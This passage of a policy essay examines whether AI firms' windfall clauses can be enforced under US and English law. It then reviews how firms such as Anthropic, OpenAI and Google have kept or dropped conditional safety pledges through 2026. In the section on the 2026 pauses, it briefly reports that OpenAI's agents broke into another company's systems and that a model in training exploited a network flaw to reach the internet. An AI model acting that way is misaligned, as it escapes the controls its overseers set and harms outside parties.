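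*The Windfall Clause* compares such a pledge to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each, when investors valued the whole company at about $100 million. The options were worth little when the board granted them. He used them in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares, for a gain of about $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been far too much to pay the head of a small company.

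The comparison supports the argument about timing better than the argument about benefit. Options gave Zuckerberg a reason to raise the share price, while a windfall clause offers shareholders only goodwill and lower political risk. The comparison also helps only while a windfall is remote. If a firm had a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years, its directors would need to identify benefits that match an expected cost of about $112 billion.

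OpenAI and Anthropic would find a windfall clause easier to defend than most firms would, because both are public benefit corporations. Any firm would need to keep its managers' personal interests out of the decision. Delaware judges have doubted whether managers who work for a nonprofit are independent when they deal with its major donors, so a firm could lose the protection of the business judgment rule if its executives held paid jobs at the distributor.

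Firms elsewhere seem to face no greater legal obstacles to signing. *England & Wales & Windfalls* does not treat directors' duties as an obstacle in English law. Under Chinese company law, firms are supposed to "bear social responsibilities", but this is an unenforceable aspiration, and O'Keefe's group stressed that it had no expertise in Chinese law.

### Whether the promise binds

A promise normally becomes a binding contract when each side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A firm that promises a donation receives nothing for it. Drafters can solve this by having the distributor promise something too, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the firm's part in them. The two promises need not be of equal value.

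If the distributor gives nothing in return, O'Keefe and colleagues invoke promissory estoppel. This normally requires proof that someone relied on the promise, but section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, drops that requirement for promises to donate to charity. In one example, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate owes the rest because the university continued its fundraising campaign.

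California and New York still require actual reliance on the promise. O'Keefe's group thinks that setting up a distributor, or persuading other firms to sign, would be enough. Either would probably make the promise binding, but the amount a court would award is less certain. Section 90 allows judges to limit the remedy "as justice requires", and a court might award the distributor only what it had spent on staff and offices instead of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Restatement's comments discourage partial awards for charitable promises, but no court has faced one this large. A genuine exchange of promises would avoid the problem at almost no cost.

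In England, a deed (a formal signed document) binds the firm even if the distributor gives nothing in return. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends using a deed, an exchange of promises or both. An exchange is safer because English courts will not order a party to perform a deed for which it received nothing.

### A shareholder suit to stop the payment

Suppose a signatory earns 2% of GWP in 2026 and owes $264 billion. A shareholder could ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction forbidding the payment. To get a permanent one, the shareholder would have to win the underlying claim, show harm that money could not repair, and show that this harm outweighed the harm the order would do to others.

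The claim should fail if the court values the clause at the time of signing. The need to show irreparable harm gives the firm less protection, because although losing money does not usually count as irreparable harm, Delaware judges appear to treat any threatened breach of directors' duties as irreparable.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely heavily on the fact that the distributor would have a contractual right to the money, because judges very rarely cancel the rights of an outsider who has done nothing wrong. In 2012, shareholders of the energy company El Paso asked a court to change the terms of its merger with Kinder Morgan. The judge thought they would probably prove their claim and suffer irreparable harm, but he refused to change the terms because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new ones.

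The protection depends on the distributor's innocence. In a 1985 takeover battle over the cosmetics company Revlon, the same court blocked payments and asset transfers that Revlon had promised a friendly bidder, because Revlon and that bidder had used them to shut out a rival. A court might likewise block payments to a distributor that the firm's own directors had set up to serve their interests.

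Most shareholders' claims would also fail because they came too late. Delaware judges usually apply a three-year limit to claims that directors breached their duties, starting from the wrongful act. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986 and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court held that payments due under a contract still in force are "legal obligations, not wrongs". A shareholder would so have to challenge a windfall clause within three years of signing, when the firm could reply that the cost was small and unlikely to arise. If a board later enlarged the clause, a new three-year period would probably begin.

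O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a remaining problem. Directors may lawfully sign because the expected cost is low, but when payment comes due, it looks like a gift that no careful director would approve. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to apply the directors' duties to the decision to sign. If that decision was reasonable, paying later is keeping a contract, as when an insurer pays a valid claim after a hurricane without wasting its shareholders' money. The alternative, barring directors from promising anything that could later harm the company, would rule out many ordinary contracts.

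That shows that directors may pay. It does not stop them from refusing if breaking the contract would be cheaper.

### Damages and efficient breach

In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, John Bridge, then a law student, argues that weak remedies could make the clause "practically unenforceable" in English courts. He says damages would fall far short of the distributor's loss, and judges would often be unable or unwilling to order the firm to perform. The firm could then commit an efficient breach, breaking the contract because paying damages costs less than performing it.

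The clause is hardest to enforce before the windfall appears in the firm's accounts. Once it does, the distributor can calculate what the firm owes and sue for it. If the firm breaks its pledge before then, the distributor has lost only a chance of future payments. English courts value a lost chance by estimating its probability, but they award nothing for "remote speculation".

Suppose a firm sells its best AI system to avoid the clause, depriving the distributor of a 50% chance of receiving $264 billion a year, starting next year. If the payments continued forever, they would be worth $2.64 trillion at a 10% discount rate, so the chance is worth $1.32 trillion. A sceptical judge who put the probability at 2% would award about $53 billion, and one who thought the chance fanciful would award nothing. The firm's engineers might know the true odds, but the distributor would need the firm's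 confidential records to prove them.

English law also limits damages to losses that both sides could have foreseen as "not unlikely" when they signed. This should be a smaller obstacle, since windfall payments are what the contract promises. But if the firm's board justified signing by recording a 1% chance of a windfall, the firm could later use that record against the distributor as evidence that the loss was remote. A lower recorded probability would make the decision to sign easier to defend but weaken a later claim for damages.

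Judges can instead order specific performance, which requires a party to do what it promised. They usually do so when money is not an adequate substitute, as in a sale of land. A windfall clause is a promise of money, so a judge may think damages are enough. An English court also will not make the firm break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith, such as the buyer of its AI system.

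A firm that has had a windfall might still gain by refusing to pay. Suppose it owes $264 billion and has a 90% chance of losing in court and having to pay in full. Refusing costs it about $238 billion on average, a saving of $26 billion before legal fees. To remove that gain, the contract would have to add about 11% to the bill of a firm that refused and lost. If the chance of losing were only 50%, the contract would have to double the bill, and an English court might strike out an addition that large as a penalty.

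This calculation leaves out the harm to the firm's reputation. Employees might leave, and a government could respond by taxing the profits the firm refused to share. These pressures could matter more than the damages, but they could also push the firm to pay even without a legally binding promise.

Bridge suggested several ways to strengthen the contract, each with a weakness:

| Drafting remedy | Purpose | Weak point |
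|---|---|---|
| Let a panel of experts decide the size of the loss | Avoids relying on a judge who doubts that AI could produce a windfall | The firm will want sceptics on the panel, experts disagree widely, and the firm knows more about its own systems |
| State in the contract that a windfall is not "remote speculation" | Stops the firm from arguing the opposite in court | A judge may treat the statement as a disguised penalty |
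| Have the distributor promise something in return | Makes specific performance possible | A judge may still think damages are enough |
| Name specific performance as the main remedy | Encourages a judge to order it and may deter a breach | English judges do not let contracts dictate when they order performance |
| Pay in a unique class of shares | Gives the distributor something it could not buy elsewhere with damages | The company's constitution or its shareholders may stand in the way |
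| Explain the clause's purpose and add general and specific duties of good faith | Covers tricks that nobody foresaw | English courts have often read such duties narrowly, and bad faith is hard to prove |
| Ban specific acts, such as transferring AI technology without notice | Gives the distributor a claim without proof of bad faith | Covers only the tricks that the drafters foresaw |

The statement that a windfall is realistic would help the distributor claim damages, but in Delaware it would also help a shareholder argue that the directors had given away something valuable.

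Bridge also recommended an experienced barrister's opinion, and concluded that even with all these changes, a well-advised firm could probably still escape the clause. His analysis concerns English law, and the parties could choose another. American law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, which would help the distributor. But Delaware judges will not use that duty to rewrite an express term, and the former shareholders of Auris Health lost their claim over one milestone for that reason.

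### A firm with trillions to spend on escape

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who has since worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, objected in 2020 that a firm could spend far more on escaping the clause than its drafters could spend on writing it. He argued that a firm making $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to avoid that year's payment. The drafters would have to anticipate this decades earlier, on a budget of perhaps $10 million, a millionth as much.

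Leike's figures fit Bostrom's original version, which had a $1 trillion ceiling. Under the 2020 brackets, a firm with a profit of $11 trillion, about 8.7% of 2026 GWP, would owe about $2 trillion, still 200,000 times the drafting budget.

Leike doubted that any court had handled such an imbalance. One of the most lopsided cases he found was McDonald's libel suit against two activists in the 1990s. The company reportedly spent several million dollars and the activists about £30,000, a ratio of less than 1,000 to one. The activists lost, though the judge upheld some of their criticisms, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

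Spending more on lawyers brings diminishing returns, especially if the contract is clear. The distributor could also raise money by promising lawyers or investors part of what it recovered. Incentive fees helped US states sue the tobacco industry in the 1990s, and their lawyers earned more than $8 billion from a $206 billion settlement.

Leike's objection is stronger as a warning about drafting, because the distributor cannot use money it raises later to fix a gap in a contract it signed decades before. The firm could also spend its money outside court, for example by lobbying for a law that cancelled the clause.

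### Ways around the clause

O'Keefe and colleagues considered three ways in which a firm might avoid payment.

**Moving profits to a related company.** A signatory could book its windfall in a subsidiary, parent or sister company that had not signed. The contract should bind the company at the top of the group, because the formula counts subsidiaries' profits, while a clause signed only by a subsidiary would not bind its parent. Accounting rules already require a parent to include the earnings of its majority-owned subsidiaries in its accounts. A transfer meant to cheat the distributor could also break the laws that protect creditors.

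A firm could pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor collects. The dividends would not reduce the sum owed, because the formula uses profits before distribution, but they could leave the firm without the money to pay it. Delaware companies must normally pay dividends from their surplus, which is calculated after subtracting debts, and a binding windfall obligation counts as a debt. However, a company without a surplus may pay dividends from the current or previous year's profits. O'Keefe's group would close this gap by requiring the firm to pay the distributor first. These protections would work only if the pledge were legally binding.

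A firm might try to avoid the clause by selling its AI to a firm that has not signed, but according to the report, the sale price counts as profit. Suppose an AI business is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If the firm sold the business for $2.4 trillion, the clause would take two-thirds of the price and leave them $0.8 trillion. Shareholders would lose from any sale below full value, and directors who accepted one would breach their duties.

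The brackets make a sale even less attractive, because a sale concentrates many years of profit in a single year. At 2026 GWP, a firm that gained $3 trillion in one year would owe about $359 billion, while a firm that earned $300 billion a year for ten years would owe less than $2 billion a year.

This reply fails if the firm sells the business before others recognise its value. Suppose a controlling shareholder believes a business unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, but outsiders think it has almost no chance. The firm sells the unit to a company that has not signed the clause, takes payment in that company's shares and passes them to its own shareholders. The recorded profit is small, so the firm owes little or nothing. If the unit succeeds, the firm's shareholders receive much of the windfall through their new shares.

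The duties that O'Keefe et al. relied on would not help here, because shareholders usually enforce them and these shareholders would have gained from the sale. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove that the unit was worth enough at the time to trigger the clause, that the firm knew or should have known this, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. English courts can disregard a sham buyer and reverse some sales made at far below value, but they protect innocent buyers.

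A simpler rule would forbid the firm to sell or exclusively license its leading AI systems unless the buyer also signed the clause. The distributor would then only need to prove that the sale or license had happened. Firms would probably resist such a rule because it would shrink the pool of buyers. The rule would also not bind a new company started by researchers who had left a signatory, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own.

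### Renegotiation

The firm may not need to break the contract if it can persuade the distributor to change it. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, explains that English and American courts generally refuse to let parties give up their power to amend a contract. Most of the cases concern clauses that ban spoken changes. He found no reported case on a complete ban on changes in a contract between two parties, but the principle would apply there too, because if both sides later agree to a change, they have also agreed to drop the ban.

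A distributor could have good reasons to accept less than the full amount. If both sides think the distributor has a 50% chance of winning $264 billion in court, it would do better, on average, by accepting any offer above $132 billion. The firm would save money, on average, by settling for any amount below $132 billion plus its legal fees. Doubts about enforcement would therefore reduce the payment even if nobody went to court. Years before a windfall, a distributor with little income might give up much more of its claim for a modest sum in cash.

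Charity law would provide some protection, because the managers of a charitable distributor could not give its claim away. But they could accept a settlement that they honestly thought was the best available.

Davis notes that if a contract gave a third party a veto over changes, the other two parties could buy its consent with part of their gain. His alternative is the "representative trustee technique", in which the contract allows changes but sends the benefit of any change to a trust with too many beneficiaries to buy off. A windfall clause could use a trust for everyone alive, one of the distributors that O'Keefe's group sketched. If the firm persuaded the distributor to accept $100 billion less, the firm would owe that $100 billion to the trust.

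Davis considers whether courts might reject the arrangement as a sham or a penalty. He found no sign that anyone had used it, and he suspects that few companies want contracts they cannot change. A windfall clause differs from most commercial contracts because the people who would lose from a change take no part in the negotiation.

A clause that could never be changed would also be risky. The World Bank could stop publishing the GWP figure used in the contract, or governments could introduce a global tax that served the same purpose as the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested an independent body to judge such a tax. That body could also approve other amendments, but the firm would then have a reason to influence its members.

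### A firm more powerful than the courts

All these protections depend on a court that can make the firm obey. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a firm with large obligations under the clause would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world". It might win lawsuits, find loopholes, or bribe or threaten lawmakers, judges, witnesses or police.

They suggested choosing courts with wide reach in countries with stable legal systems, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. The fee rule would partly answer Leike's concern about unequal budgets. Access to the AI would be harder to secure, because the distributor would need it most when the firm was already refusing to cooperate.

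O'Keefe's group also proposed giving the distributor an ownership stake in the firm. But elsewhere in the report they recommended shares without votes, to avoid legal problems over control of the company. Such shares would give the distributor a claim on the firm's money but no power to replace directors who refused to pay. Giving up some profits under the clause would slightly reduce the firm's power, but only after it had paid. The group conceded that the rule of law depends on factors "far beyond the purview of this single project".

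## How other conditional pledges by AI firms have fared

OpenAI has never carried out its stop-and-assist pledge, and no firm has had to pay under a windfall clause. The closest evidence is from other promises AI firms have made about future events, such as a model becoming dangerous or a laboratory building AGI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all faced the sacrifices such promises require, or have seen them approaching.

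| Promise | Trigger | When it came under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google lets an ethics board control any AGI that its subsidiary DeepMind builds (reported) | DeepMind builds AGI | From 2014, when Google had to set up the board | No members ever named; the agreement's current status is unknown |
| Anthropic adds strong safeguards to models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has this ability | May 2025 | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
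| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards are not ready | A model is about to pass a danger threshold | February 2026, before the trigger | Dropped |
| OpenAI releases no model above "medium" risk | A model still scores above medium with safeguards in place | April 2025, before the trigger | Replaced |
| OpenAI halts development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | A model reaches Critical | August 2026 | Partly kept |

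### Google's agreement with DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for a reported £400 million in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described a contract between the two companies called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

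Like OpenAI's AGI clause, DeepMind's agreement with Google would have kept AGI from the company that paid for it. But Microsoft was an independent company that could sue OpenAI. DeepMind had the clearest right to enforce its agreement, but it was a subsidiary of Google, the company the agreement restrained.

The AGI trigger has never been tested, and Futurism reported that some of the magazine's sources doubted DeepMind would ever build AGI. Google's duty to set up the board did not depend on AGI and applied immediately. Three years after the sale, a journalist was still asking about the board in the Oxford Martin School's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, and neither company had named the board's members.

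The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for more independence after years of talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. The merged company's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility lead an internal council that checks projects against Google's AI principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads a separate internal AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). Neither council resembles an outside board with the power to withhold AGI from Google.

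Google may still be bound by the contract, since neither company has published it or announced its end. The case therefore suggests that an unpublished promise can lapse without outsiders being able to tell, but it is poor evidence that firms break AGI agreements.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the policy was the first of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

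Anthropic kept the first part of its pledge to come due. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to guard against, while the new one excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users, not from stolen models.

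Anthropic replaced its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, before the pledge's trigger was met. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company wanted to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", though the purpose of a conditional pledge is to bind a firm before it is tempted to act otherwise.

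Anthropic had been loosening the pledge for some time. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through three versions:

- In 2023 Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.
- In 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.
- In 2026 it started from a lower level of safeguards and promised stronger ones only if it had a clear lead or its competitors were also careful.

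The 2026 terms apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

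Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic feared, a close race in which one competitor is careless. In May 2025 Anthropic had to add safeguards because it was uncertain about a model's abilities. Under the new terms, it is free to proceed when it is uncertain about its competitors, which will often be the case because it cannot inspect their unreleased models.

Anthropic's lead condition is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's Charter, under which the developer that is behind gives way. If Anthropic were clearly ahead and close to AGI, OpenAI would have to stop competing and Anthropic would have to slow down until its model was safe. Together the two promises could end a race. But if OpenAI kept competing, Anthropic might lose its significant lead and its duty to delay.

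Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this was better than maintaining a promise it would not honour. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

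They oppose the change, arguing that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act, while a report that admits high risk and defends going ahead will not. Anthropic's honesty makes its current policy more informative, but it also confirms that keeping the original promise became too great a disadvantage once competitors were close.

Anthropic can change the policy without any outsider's agreement. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer must propose the change, and its board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Some changes strengthened the policy, for example by letting the trust demand outside reviews of risk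 reports. Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its competitor terms do not cover.

### OpenAI's competitor-adjustment clause

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. The second version (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It has two danger levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

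If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A rival's progress has the opposite effect under the stop-and-assist pledge. The two rules can coexist because the Charter never covered careless rivals. But if OpenAI decides that a competitor is careless, it owes that competitor no help and may also be able to relax its own safeguards.

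The conditions are less strict than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous system that anyone can use, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could most easily meet the condition on added risk in the situation the clause describes. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but how low that minimum is depends on the least careful developer.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus said OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". OpenAI has not acknowledged using the clause, so these criticisms remain predictions.

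Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new version still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the change was smaller than the earlier statement alone suggests. Even so, OpenAI removed a fixed limit three months before it first treated a model as High in biology.

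In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title by examining which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. The framework's decision rules help explain this conclusion, since an internal safety group recommends safeguards but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by the Safety and Security Committee.

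The framework's firmest rule for Critical models was that OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, its next model. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but it did not stop all development.

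OpenAI could reply that it had not yet made a final finding, so the rule did not strictly apply. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later with restrictions on its cyber abilities. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document two weeks before the classification, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rule probably slowed OpenAI down, but OpenAI also wrote the standard and decided when it had been met.

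### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed important work three times in 2026 without any finding about AGI.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons.

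On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)).

These decisions delayed work and raised computing costs. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the new controls added 20% to the computing needed during development. For a company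 spending $10 billion a year on that computing, that would add $2 billion.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model after it had dropped its pledge to pause. By the start of December, the delay had reached at least six weeks. Outside the two situations in its competitor terms, Anthropic had promised only to consider a delay. A firm may therefore act without having promised to, though a written promise does not guarantee that it will.

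The pauses are still weak evidence that a firm would keep the stop-and-assist pledge. They lasted days or weeks, the companies kept selling their existing products, and each company decided for itself when to resume. If OpenAI stopped competing with a rival near AGI, the halt would have no obvious end and could lose the company $30 billion a year, 15 times the computing cost in the example above.

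The dangers were also immediate, as OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems and state attorneys general were investigating. Caution, legal risk and concern for its reputation all gave OpenAI reason to slow down, so the episode doesn't show how much each one mattered. OpenAI also did not have to slow down alone, because Anthropic's leaders were calling for a slower pace too.

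### Scores on the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and openness, and Apple joined in 2024. Most of the commitments had no trigger beyond the development of a powerful new model. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

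The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities. For each indicator, the researchers searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
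| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%.

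Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote them. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because companies without audio or image models passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams real authority.

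Companies had the lowest average score on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only five companies scored any points, and three of them shared the top score of 66.7%. If all five had scored 66.7%, the average would have been only 20.8%, so the lower figure must be right.

A company could get a low score and still have kept its commitments, because companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and some have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Companies with high scores might have done the same work without making a commitment. The scoring was also generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores measure published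 activity better than they measure what companies gave up to keep their commitments, and they were given before OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety policies in 2025 and 2026.

### Why some promises held

The promises that firms at least partly kept concerned dangers in models they already had or were about to release. Anthropic added safeguards when it had a specific model to release, and OpenAI paused work when it had one it could not confidently contain. The pause pledge and DeepMind's AGI agreement concerned more distant events, and both had weakened or disappeared from view before those events happened.

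Precise wording helped only when the firm could not easily change it. The security standard that Anthropic narrowed was quite detailed, and OpenAI's "medium" limit was a clear rule, but both companies rewrote their promises instead of openly breaking them. OpenAI did the same with its profit cap, as did OpenAI and Microsoft with the AGI clause.

A pledge should be harder to rewrite when an outsider can object, but these cases offer little direct evidence on this because none of the pledges gave an independent outsider a known right to enforce it. The AGI clause gave such a right only to Microsoft, which used it for its own benefit.

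Governments are now taking on some of this role. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about nine minutes of sales for a company with $60 billion in annual revenue. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

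Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and suggested that companies report on their progress six months after signing. Such a report would have revealed by the end of 2014 that the DeepMind board was missing. It would have revealed less about Anthropic's pause pledge, which Anthropic dropped publicly and with an explanation.

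Firms dropped, replaced or appear to have let lapse three of the five promises, but five is too few to give a reliable rate. If the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15% to 95%. They aren't a random sample, since four come from two companies that watch and copy each other. Immediate dangers are also usually easier to observe and describe precisely, so it is unclear from these cases which of these likely causes of success matters most. Reporters are more likely to notice a firm that abandons a promise than one that quietly keeps it, which probably makes the record look worse than it is.
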